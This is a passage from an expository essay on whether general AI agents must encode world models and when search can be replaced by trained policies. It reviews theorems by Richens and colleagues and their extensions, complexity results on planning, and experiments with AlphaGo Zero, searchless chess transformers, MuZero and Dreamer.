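For the door, with P = 0.3, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.42/90), or about 0.068. The observer can therefore estimate the probability to within 0.07 by asking about goals with 50 attempts. (Here n is the depth; using the number of attempts, 50, by mistake would give 0.098.) For a bound of 0.01, the robot would have to meet the regret condition for goals with more than 2,300 attempts, at a depth of almost 4,700.

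An unreliable agent's behaviour can also reveal a lot about its model if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent need only achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, but goals of 450 attempts give the same bound of 0.068. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that mostly fails at very long tasks must have learned an accurate model.

Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, five times that probability. The event will not occur in fifty attempts 95% of the time, so an optimal agent can bet as if it were impossible. The tampering in the SmartVault was such a rare event. An agent could meet the regret condition at a fairly large depth and still encode nothing about the rare events that matter most to its owner.

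### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the query on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most 5 different states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount. Every group failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The query still recovered models from these agents, and at a goal depth of 100, the average error in a transition probability fell from 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.032 for those trained on 10,000.

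These averages are hard to judge without a baseline. For each action, the probabilities of the 20 states add up to 1, so guessing zero for all of them would give an average error of only 0.05, and the agents needed about 5,000 steps to beat that. But two probability distributions over 20 states can't differ by more than 0.1 on average, so an average error of 0.156 suggests either that the recovered numbers don't add up to 1 or that the average covers only the outcomes that can occur. In the second case, guessing zero would give an error of at least 0.2, and the agents' results look much better.

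A bigger limitation is that the agents in the experiment were planners. Each one learned a table of transition probabilities from its wandering and planned its actions with that table. The query did not use the table, so the experiment does show that a model can be recovered from behaviour alone. It can't show that an agent trained without a model acquires one, which is the point in dispute.

### Short-sighted agents and changed environments

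At a depth of 1, an observer learns nothing useful from the theorem. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method would do better with a myopic agent, which they define as one that is optimal for goals that have to come true immediately after its first action. Whatever such an agent chooses would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, and in that world any given transition probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

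A robot whose only goal is to have the door open on the next step needs to know whether a push or a kick works more often, but not whether they work 30% and 20% of the time or 90% and 80%. Its choice reveals which action is at least as good as the other. A myopic policy therefore carries some information about the world, in the form of rankings, much like the one-reward policies that Harwood and colleagues studied.

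An earlier theorem is about changes in the environment instead of the goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which. The 2025 paper shows that adapting to these changes takes strictly more knowledge than reaching many goals in a fixed environment.

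Suppose a red lamp comes on whenever the door locks. As long as the building stays the same, the robot only has to know that the lamp is on when the door is locked. If an electrician disconnects the lamp, the robot has to know that the lock controls the lamp and not the reverse. Otherwise it will take the dark lamp to mean that the door is unlocked.

### Agents that gamble or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions in the 2025 proof. One is that the agent never randomises. An agent that randomises could toss a coin whenever it faced an either-or goal. It would then achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, which meets the regret condition with δ = 0.5, but its choices would reveal nothing. The new proof therefore requires δ to be below 0.5 and uses which button the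 agent is more likely to press. The error bound is looser, so an agent that randomises still needs a model, but the model can be less accurate. For the swing door, with 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.113 instead of 0.068.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The observer can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of joining hundreds of sequences. The swing door opens on the next push with probability 0.3. It sticks three times in a row with probability 0.343, and four times in a row with probability 0.240. An optimal robot will therefore choose the goal of sticking three times over the goal of opening once, and opening once over sticking four times. From those two choices, the observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318, a tighter range than the ten-push goals gave.

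The other restriction is that the agent sees the full state. Cifuentes proves that the result holds without this restriction, even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. This sounds absurd, because it means an agent that never knows where it is must still know how the world works.

This is because the goals in the proof require very little of the agent. Once the robot has pressed a button, wandering at random is an optimal strategy, since it will eventually reach the door and the goals set no time limit. Choosing the button is the only step that takes intelligence. A robot with a dead camera that couldn't find its way to the ward would therefore satisfy the regret condition for these goals, as long as it knew the odds for the door.

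As Cifuentes points out, the result might fail if the goals penalised delay. It also depends on the goals referring to the real state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about that world.

### Patchy competence

The regret condition has to hold for every goal in the relevant family, but real agents are good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any δ below 1, every suboptimal deterministic agent without memory, meaning one that chooses its action from the current state and the goal alone, violates the condition at some depth.

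Roughly, this is because small shortfalls multiply, as prediction errors do over a long plan. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on each sub-goal does less than 1% as well as possible on a sequence of 500. The 2025 theorem still holds, since it concerns a fixed depth, and the proof doesn't cover agents with memory. But this weakens the inference that an agent with a high failure rate must have an arbitrarily accurate model, because the inference requires δ to stay fixed as the goals get longer, and it never does for agents of this kind.

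Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. An agent that does well on these goals must encode the probability of that transition, but this implies nothing about its knowledge of other transitions. They tested this in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door where certification had succeeded, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. It often got stuck going in circles when they put a pen and paper where certification had failed.

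This is a more believable picture of competent agents than uniform near-optimality. But the certification step needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. This is a serious limitation, since it means the method can audit an agent only in an environment that the auditors already understand. The agents in this work also planned with a learned model, like those in the 2025 experiment.

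Lu and colleagues also report a much tighter error bound of 0.67% at n = 100, compared with 5.31% for the 2025 theorem. But their n is the number of trials as well as the goal depth, so part of that gap probably comes from the different definitions of n.

### "No model-free path"

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for training agents without a model. They are right that a policy that meets the regret condition encodes a model, however it was trained. Anyone who has the policy can also turn it into a predictor with a page of code, because the same query program works for every such agent.

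The theorem also implies that learning the policy takes at least as much information about the environment as learning the model would, because the query converts the policy into a model. This holds even when the training is model-free.

Model-free training may still work, because the theorem places no limits on training methods. If it produced a policy that met the theorem's condition, that policy would encode a model even though its developers had never trained a separate predictor. Experiments have to determine whether training one would have been more efficient.

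The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model. A robot could make the right bets at the swing door by reading them off a card, as the hospital robot did with its routes, or by working out the binomial sums each time, and the query would recover the same number either way. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. So the theorem supports the claim that competent policies encode models, for one demanding kind of competence, but has no bearing on whether they plan internally. We would have to look inside trained networks to find out whether training tends to produce robots that look up their bets or calculate them. How large the card would have to be is a question for complexity theory.

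Encoding a model may also be the easy part of acting competently. In chess, the transition function is little more than the rules, which fit on a page. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover chess, because captured pieces never return.) A policy could encode the rules perfectly and still lose every game, because the hard part of chess is working out their consequences. A proof that strong players must encode the rules would therefore not show whether those players look ahead.

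A further objection is that the theorem comes close to assuming what it proves. For every action in every state, the agent must pick whether an outcome is more likely to occur at most 3 times in 10 or more than 3 times. This is in effect a question about transition probabilities, so it's hardly surprising that the probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices. Harwood and colleagues say the class of goals feels unnatural, which is part of their reason for studying ordinary rewards instead.

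The 2025 paper provides material for a reply. Any choice between two uncertain courses of action is a bet, including the maintenance robot's choice between making the repair and fetching an engineer. Richens and colleagues also expect that many other sets of simple tasks would be enough for the proof, and the runs of successes and failures in Cifuentes's version partly support this.

The reply has some force, but ordinary choices give only coarse information about an agent's probabilities. Suppose the repair takes three steps that each work with probability p, and the robot finds an engineer half the time. Its decision shows only whether p³ is above 0.5, or equivalently whether p is above about 0.79. To estimate p precisely, the observer would need many such decisions, with alternatives whose chances of success differ by small amounts. A good human technician makes such decisions well when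 they occasionally come up, but can't give calibrated odds on everything that could happen in the building. The technician is competent by any normal standard, but isn't a general agent in the theorem's sense.

The same is true of any agent acting in a world too large to model. Richens and colleagues point out that where nobody can feasibly learn how the environment works, no agent can be sure of meeting the regret condition for long goals. They present this as a limit on how capable AI can become, but it also limits the theorem. The systems people most want to know about will probably not meet the condition, and the theorem guarantees nothing about what such systems encode. It is encouraging that the small experiment recovered a model even from agents that failed at some goals, but those agents had a model to begin with.

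This also complicates the use that Richens and colleagues suggest for their result, which is to extract a model from a highly capable agent and check the safety of its plans in domains that its overseers don't understand. To trust the extracted model, the overseers would have to know that the agent comes close to the best possible performance. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the world under which the same behaviour looks competent. In a domain that nobody understands, the best possible performance is also unknown, so it would be very hard to tell whether the agent is competent or only looks competent under a false model.

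## When a short policy cannot replace search

A page of code can turn a sufficiently general policy into a predictor, as the bets on the swing door showed, but turning a predictor into a good policy can take far more computation, as it does in chess. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory and hardware a problem requires, can sometimes prove that no good policy is both short and fast, even for a very simple world. Designers must then accept mistakes, build an enormous system, or let the system compute for longer before it acts.

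### Twenty doors

Suppose the hospital robot locks up at night. It passes 20 doors in order and leaves each one open or shut, without going back. A fire officer has written a list of rules that each name three doors, such as "door 3 open, or door 7 shut, or door 12 open", and the robot succeeds if the final arrangement satisfies every rule. Computer scientists call the problem of finding such an arrangement 3-SAT. The effect of each action is trivial to predict, because every door stays as the robot leaves it.

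The right choice at door 1 can depend on all the other doors. The problem is easier when each rule covers only two doors. For example, door 2 must be open if door 1 is, door 3 must be open if door 2 is, and so on up to door 20, but doors 1 and 20 can't both be open. A robot that opens door 1 can't satisfy the rules when it reaches door 20, which it could have foreseen by following one chain of forced choices. A rule about three doors usually leaves two ways to satisfy it, so the chains branch, and every known method takes exponentially more steps in the worst case as the number of doors grows. Twenty doors have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible arrangements.

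If the rules never change, the robot needs only a card with 20 entries. But if the officer writes a new list of 90 rules every evening, a card with one line for each possible list would be far too long. There are 9,120 possible three-door rules, which make about 10²¹⁸ possible lists.

A network could still choose correctly in a single pass. It would have one input for each possible rule and one hidden unit for each arrangement, connected to the inputs for the 1,140 rules that the arrangement breaks. A unit switches off if any of those rules is on tonight's list. The robot opens door 1 if any unit that is still on represents an arrangement with door 1 open. This network arguably plans too, since it checks every arrangement at once. It needs about 1.2 billion connections, roughly the size of a small language model, and the same design for 40 doors would need about 10¹⁶.

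A search program of a few lines handles 20 doors in under a second. The same program works for 40 doors, but checking every arrangement then takes about a million times as long. The network, by contrast, has to be larger to handle more doors.

### Why planning is hard in the worst case

Researchers often describe planning problems in a format called STRIPS. A situation is a list of facts that are true or false, each action has preconditions and effects, and the goal is a set of facts to bring about. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

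A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size (like n² rather than 2ⁿ), however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. Most computer scientists believe that no program can solve them in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

Bylander points out that this result applies to every kind of planner, including reactive ones, so looking ahead doesn't avoid the worst case. A program that looks ahead can still compute for longer on a hard problem, whereas a policy that makes one fixed pass through a network does the same amount of computation on every problem.

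A program can solve some restricted planning problems in polynomial time, such as those in which every action has a single effect and requires only that certain facts be true. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, is one example. The arm can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, without comparing alternatives. However, finding the shortest way to rearrange the blocks is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as 3-SAT. Whether this task needs search therefore depends on whether competence requires using the fewest moves.

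### How far a plan can be compressed

Plans can also be long. With 20 disks, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, but a short recipe generates them all: move the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, then move the smaller ones back on top. In *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, Bäckström and Jonsson (2014) ask whether every solvable planning problem has a plan with a short representation that is quick to read, where "short" and "quick" mean polynomial in the size of the problem.

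| What a designer might hope for | What would follow if it existed |
|---|---|
| One fast program that produces a plan's actions one after another, or any single action on request, for every solvable problem | P = NP |
| A separate short card for each solvable problem, from which one can quickly read any step | The polynomial hierarchy collapses |
| A separate short card for each solvable problem that quickly gives the steps in order | The hierarchy collapses if checking the cards is fairly easy; otherwise the question is open |
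| A short hint for each environment that lets a fast program tell whether a plan exists for any start and goal | The polynomial hierarchy collapses |

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes built on top of these. It collapses if all the levels above some point are the same. Most complexity theorists expect neither P = NP nor a collapse. Assuming that the hierarchy doesn't collapse is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make it collapse.

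The proof of the first result turns a list of door rules into a planning problem. The first action has to commit the plan to proving either that some arrangement of the doors satisfies every rule or that none does. The rest of the plan gives the proof, either by setting the doors to an arrangement that works or by going through every arrangement and finding a broken rule in each. One of these plans always exists, so a program that quickly produced the plan's first action would also quickly solve 3-SAT.

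Each of these planning problems has a short card, but the card is hard to find. For 20 doors, 21 bits are enough, one to record whether a good arrangement exists and 20 to describe it. The proof of the second result therefore uses a single enormous plan that goes through every possible list of rules for a given number of doors and reports whether each can be satisfied. With a short card that gave quick access to any step of this plan, one could quickly tell whether any list can be satisfied, including the hard ones.

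The result about hints comes closest to describing a trained policy. The environment is fixed, training time is unlimited, and the finished weights are the hint. The hint can be anything of polynomial length, even one that no computer could find. The theorem covers only whether a plan exists, not which action to take, but Bäckström and Jonsson also cite a result from 2000 about reactive plans, which map each state to an action. In general, such plans can't be compact, fast and correct at the same time.

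A short policy can also contain a planner. Bäckström and Jonsson show that if every action can be undone, there is always a short policy that gives the steps of a plan in order. The policy runs a slow planning program, and keeps doing and undoing some harmless action until the program finds the next useful step. A robot following this policy might spend an extremely long time opening and shutting one door before moving on, but it would meet the time limit for every action and eventually reach its goal.

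### Comparing the predictor, the policy and the value function

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) turns 3-SAT into a reinforcement learning task. The agent can give up on its first move for a reward of 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time and gets a reward of 1 if they satisfy the formula. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the predictive model, but it can't represent the best first move or the value function, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NP. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using "and", "or", "not" and majority votes. Assuming TC⁰ ≠ NP is weaker than assuming P ≠ NP.

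In the second task, the agent sees a diagram of a logic circuit and can work out one gate at a time. It gets a reward if the final gate turns out to be 1. The best policy is to work out any gate whose inputs are already known. But predicting whether the reward will come requires evaluating the whole circuit, and no network of fixed depth and polynomial width can do that unless TC⁰ = P. So this agent can act perfectly without being able to predict whether it will succeed.

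*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) had already shown, without relying on an unproven assumption, that a predictor can be simpler than a value function. In its simplest example, each action flips two of n bits, and the goal is to make them all zero. If the bits are 20 lamps, the robot can switch them all off only if an even number are lit, so the value function has to distinguish even from odd. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can't do this if they have only "and", "or" and "not" gates. But the result doesn't cover policies, and a good policy here is simple, since the robot just has to switch off two lit lamps at a time. Neural networks of fixed depth can also count, which is why Feng and Zhong looked for harder tasks.

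*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) measures a function's complexity by the number of straight pieces in its graph. In its example, the state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number and keeps only the fractional part, and one of the two actions also adds a tiny amount. The agent gets a reward when the number is at least a half. With an effective horizon of 20 steps, the function that predicts the next state has at most three pieces for each action, while the best policy has 2²¹, about two million. Even a policy that earns only 92% of the best possible reward needs exponentially many pieces as the horizon grows, so a network of fixed depth and polynomial width cannot represent one. Using the predictor to look k steps ahead cuts the number of pieces required by a factor of roughly 2ᵏ.

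However, the policy looks much simpler in binary. Doubling the number shifts its digits one place to the left, and the best action depends only on the 21st digit. A robot that received the digits as separate inputs could ignore all but the 21st. A policy's complexity can therefore depend heavily on how the agent receives its observations.

Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 random tasks whose predictors had at most four pieces for each action. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% of tasks had policies with over 1,000 pieces. On one task, a value-learning method failed to approach the best reward even with 16,384 hidden units, which the paper attributes to a lack of capacity. A network that size can represent up to 16,385 pieces, enough for the best policy, which had 765, but not for the value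 function, which had about 40,000. The experiment therefore shows a problem with learning values and leaves open whether a policy trained directly would have done better.

Zhu and colleagues also fitted small networks to data from simulated robots, as did Feng and Zhong. In both papers, predictors had lower errors than value functions, and in Feng and Zhong's, the errors for policies fell in between. These results support the theory only weakly, because the target policies and values came from trained networks, so networks could clearly represent them. Also, in a simulator with short time steps, the next state is often close to the current one, so a predictor can do fairly well by almost copying its input.

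### How much data each route needs

A network might easily represent a policy but take far too long to learn it. Dong and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons of how much experience is needed to learn a policy directly and to plan with a learned model, and the gap varies greatly between settings.

When the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state, the best guarantees for the two approaches differ only by a factor that is polynomial in the length of the task.

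*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) studies a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. It proves a gap of order d between the two kinds of method, where d is the number of variables in the state. The gap arises mostly because a predictive model gets more information from each step. If the state has 50 variables, the model learns from 50 numbers at each step, while a value function learns from one.

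*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proves that model-free learning can need exponentially more data than model-based learning when the state consists of many variables that each depend on only a few others, as in the hospital with ten independent locks. But the proof relies on rewards being rare, and it uses a narrow definition of model-free learning that doesn't fit the oversized networks people usually train.

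These results support the claim that, for at least some kinds of task, learning a predictor is the route to competence that requires the least experience. They don't measure the computation needed to turn the predictor into actions, and for the fire officer's lists that computation is the whole difficulty.

### Complicated worlds with simple answers

The right action can be simple even when the world is hard to predict. A thermostat that turns on the heating when the ward drops below 20 degrees works well, although predicting the room's air currents would take a large simulation. Dong and colleagues point out in a footnote that part of the state can be arbitrarily hard to predict while the reward depends only on the rest.

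A planner doesn't have to predict the air currents either. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a predictor with limited capacity should be accurate only about what matters for planning. The definition uses the Bellman update, which takes a policy π and a guess v at the value of each state, and calculates a new value by looking one step ahead:

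new v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)].

Given a set of policies and a set of functions v, two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every pair of a policy and a function from those sets.

Suppose a lift drops the robot 2, 4 or 6 minutes from the ward, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average is 4 minutes. A model in which the lift always stops 4 minutes away is wrong half the time, but a robot built to minimise its average time does just as well with it.

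Now suppose the medicine has to arrive within 5 minutes of the robot leaving the lift. The true chance of success is 75%, but the crude model predicts 100%. If the stairs offer a 90% chance, a robot using the crude model will wrongly choose the lift. The crude model was equivalent for the earlier value function but is not for this one.

As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models pass the test. If the set includes every policy and value function, only a fully accurate model passes, because one could choose a value function that is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, and its expectation is the probability of reaching that state. Similarly, in the theorems about agents with many goals, more goals require a more detailed model.

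Grimm suggests that value equivalence explains the success of several systems, including MuZero. A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), points out that the usual ways of learning a model ignore how the model will be used, and so may use capacity on irrelevant details. Value equivalence therefore weakens the objection that the world is too complicated to predict. But it also makes the claim that competence needs a predictor less informative, because for a single task a crude enough predictor may be hard to distinguish from a table of values. It probably also loses some of the data advantage, because a model trained only to get values right doesn't learn from every variable it observes.

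### Typical tasks and approximate success

Worst-case theorems describe what happens as problems grow if every answer must be correct. They don't rule out a good network for 20 doors or show how often hard cases come up.

The 3-SAT task is usually easy at the first move. Feng and Zhong use formulas with as many rules as variables, which would give the robot 20 rules for 20 doors. Almost every such random list has a solution, so the robot is nearly always right not to give up. The difficult random lists have roughly 90 rules, and about half of them have no solution. A robot that sets the doors at random satisfies a whole list of 20 rules about 7% of the time, but it satisfies a list of 90 only about six times in a million. If it got credit for each rule separately, it would score 87.5% on average in both cases.

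Bylander accepts heuristics as valid when partial or approximate solutions are good enough. The 92% result from Dong and colleagues shows that accepting a slightly suboptimal solution doesn't always help, but it applies to a task they designed for the purpose and to networks of fixed depth. They point out that a network with one layer for each step of the horizon could represent the value function, though they found such networks hard to train.

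They also looked for the same problem in realistic simulations, including a humanoid body, a robot hand turning a cube and several tasks with a robot arm. They found no task where a large enough network was unable to represent values that gave the best known performance. With plenty of training data, adding their planner didn't improve performance further. But those tasks depend mostly on coordination and have little in common with a fire officer's list. Chess is closer to such a list, and people have trained networks to play it without search.

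## Experiments that add or remove planning

Researchers test how much an agent depends on planning by switching it off, either when the agent acts or at one stage of its training, and measuring how much worse it performs. They test both because a network that plays chess well without search might play far better with it, and might owe its skill to planning done during training. Board games suit these experiments because the rules determine exactly what position follows each move, so any change in strength comes from the search and not from prediction errors.

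### The same network with and without search

The best-known comparison comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind built in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes a single network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. In training, the program played against itself and ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations before every move. The search usually found better moves than the network's first choice, so training adjusted the network to match the moves the search chose and to predict the actual winners. The improved network then made the next searches stronger.

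After the program had trained for 40 days on 29 million games, Silver and colleagues entered two versions of it in a tournament. The version that used search, with 5 seconds per move, had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point advantage means winning about 75% of games. If the Elo formula holds for a gap as large as 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

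But the network alone was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, and that version searched using 176 graphics processors. So even without search, AlphaGo Zero was still extremely competent by the standard of most human players.

The network's rating of 3,055 also doesn't measure how well a network could play without search in either training or play, because this network had spent 40 days learning to reproduce a search's choices.

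The gap between playing with and without search persists in more recent work. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a chess network that rated 1,658 when it played from its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the first, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, over 1,200 points above the larger network without search.

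*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search. Jones used AlphaZero's method, which is close to AlphaGo Zero's, to train about 200 agents to play Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, sizes at which another program can play perfectly, so Jones could compare the agents against a fixed standard. On the largest board, an agent trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

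Suppose an agent examines 225 positions per move. With ten times the training it needs only 15, and with a hundred times the training it needs only one, which means no search at all. Whether the extra training is worth the money depends on how often the agent plays. Ten times the training adds nine times the original training cost and saves 14/15 of the cost of playing, so it pays off once playing with the original agent would have cost about ten times as much as training it. A company serving millions of users may well pass that point, but a laboratory solving one hard problem won't.

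Jones was surprised that substituting training for search took so little extra computation, since a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. However, his agents ran a 64-node search throughout training, so more training also meant more planning. He also found that the computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. One would expect such exponential growth from the worst-case theorems, although results from small Hex boards can't confirm them.

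### A chess player trained on a planner's answers

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without searching. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each, which gave 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the network estimates the value of each legal move and picks the highest, without predicting the positions that would follow.

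The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human opponents, which is grandmaster level. Nearly every game soon reaches a position that no training game contained, so the network can't have memorised its moves. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

Against other programs it did much less well. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included two self-taught engines, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without search:

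| Player | Policy alone | Values alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | – | – | 2711 |

AlphaZero and Leela ran 400 simulations per move when they searched. Their "values alone" versions still plan a little, because they use the rules to generate the position after each legal move and then choose the best one. Even that single step of look-ahead added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

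The transformer finished 412 Elo points behind the Stockfish engine that supplied its training data, so it would score about 9% against that engine. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out the gap between the transformer's rating of 2895 against people and its rating of 2299 among engines. Elo ratings depend on the pool of opponents, so anyone who quotes the higher rating as proof that search is unnecessary should also quote the lower one.

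A bigger problem for that claim is that the training data came from Stockfish's searches, which would have taken one processor about 8,864 days, or 24 years. Ruoss and colleagues moved the search from play into the training data. Their experiment is strong evidence that amortisation can work well in chess and that a competent player doesn't need to search when it moves, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have trained such a player without a planner.

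Later searchless players have the same ancestry. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network distilled from Leela Chess Zero. When its developers put this network back into the full engine, the engine finished ahead of fields that included Stockfish in several elite computer tournaments. A better network thus improves play with search as well as without it, and the strongest programs still use both. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on a standard computer chess list in April 2026. (They come from another pool, so nobody should subtract 2895 from them.)

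*Beyond Search-Imitation* argues that imitating a player that searches is a poor way to train one that doesn't. The player without search is weaker and will reach positions that rarely occur in the searching player's games. The paper instead has the searchless network play against itself and learn from wins, draws and losses. This is closer to the missing experiment, but the network starts as a Chessformer trained on Leela's searches, so it has already benefited from planning.

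### What planning does for MuZero

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents MuZero as the system that removed this requirement, since it learns its own abstract predictor and searches with that. MuZero runs in a loop:

1. An encoder turns the recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
2. A tree search explores possible actions from there. For each new action, the predictor takes the current hidden state and the action, and outputs the next hidden state and the expected reward. Two further outputs give a value for the new state and a policy, which says how promising each next action looks.
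3. After a fixed number of simulations, the agent picks an action, usually one that the search tried often.
4. The agent stores what happened. In training, it runs the predictor along the actions it actually took, and adjusts everything so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the policy matches the search's preferences, and the values match the returns that followed.

The predictor only has to be accurate about rewards, values and policies, not about what the screen or board will look like. This is roughly the requirement of value equivalence.

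The policy has a strong influence on what the search examines. At each point, the search picks the action a with the highest

Q(a) + 1.25 × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value found so far, π(a) is the policy's probability for that action, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. Suppose the search has tried one action 8 times, with an average value of 0.5 and a policy probability of 0.6. It scores 0.75. A second action, tried once, has a value of 0.4. If the policy gives it a probability of 0.3, it scores 0.96 and the search tries it next. If the policy gives it only 0.02, it scores 0.44 and the search leaves it alone.

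In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested the parts of this loop separately by training versions of MuZero that used its full search at some stages and not at others. They used eight tasks: three Pac-Man-like or Atari games, three simulated bodies to control, Go on a small board, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the complete MuZero gets 100.

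| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Working out what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from planning during training. Search gave the policy better choices to imitate, and acting on those choices took the agent to situations that a weaker player would never have reached. Searching after training mattered a lot in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum, but added little in most of the other tasks.

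Hamrick and colleagues found that very simple planning was often enough. When they limited the search tree to two steps, agents still learned reasonably good policies, even in Sokoban and Go. The researchers concluded that model-based methods may not be necessary for strong final performance in some domains.

This is probably the cleanest experiment, because the versions differed only in how they used search. But even the weakest version used the model to look one step ahead when computing its training targets, so none was truly model-free. Each agent was also tested on the same task it had trained on for a long time, and a policy is most likely to make search redundant under those conditions.

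In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2024), He, Moerland and colleagues found a larger benefit from search. In their three tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout), MuZero with search did substantially better than its policy alone throughout training. They warn that this benefit may not come from the learned predictor, since the search also uses the learned value function. They also cite later work in which an improved MuZero became strong at Go with only two or four simulations per move. Such a small search seems unlikely to involve much careful look-ahead.

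### Predictors that only help with training

Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, plans only in the background, by training its policy entirely on imagined trajectories. DreamerV3 learned from scratch to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long sequence of preparatory steps. In 2025, Dreamer 4 found diamonds after learning only from recordings of people playing, though in fewer than 1% of attempts.

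Model-free agents are competitive with Dreamer on shared benchmarks. On Atari 100k, which gives an agent about two hours of play in each of 26 games, the model-free agent BBF scored well above DreamerV3 in 2023. EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero that uses search, outscored BBF the following year. MR.Q, a model-free agent from 2025, beat DreamerV3 at controlling simulated bodies but lost to it on an Atari benchmark with longer training. No approach has won consistently, which counts against the view that planning is the key to learning quickly.

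"Model-free" is a slightly misleading name for BBF and MR.Q, because both also train to predict their own internal description of what will follow an action. This extra training improves the description. They then choose actions by estimated value, without using the predictions. Their success counts against the claim that competence requires explicit planning, but it arguably supports the claim that learning a predictor is the most efficient way to become competent.

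### New goals and new mazes

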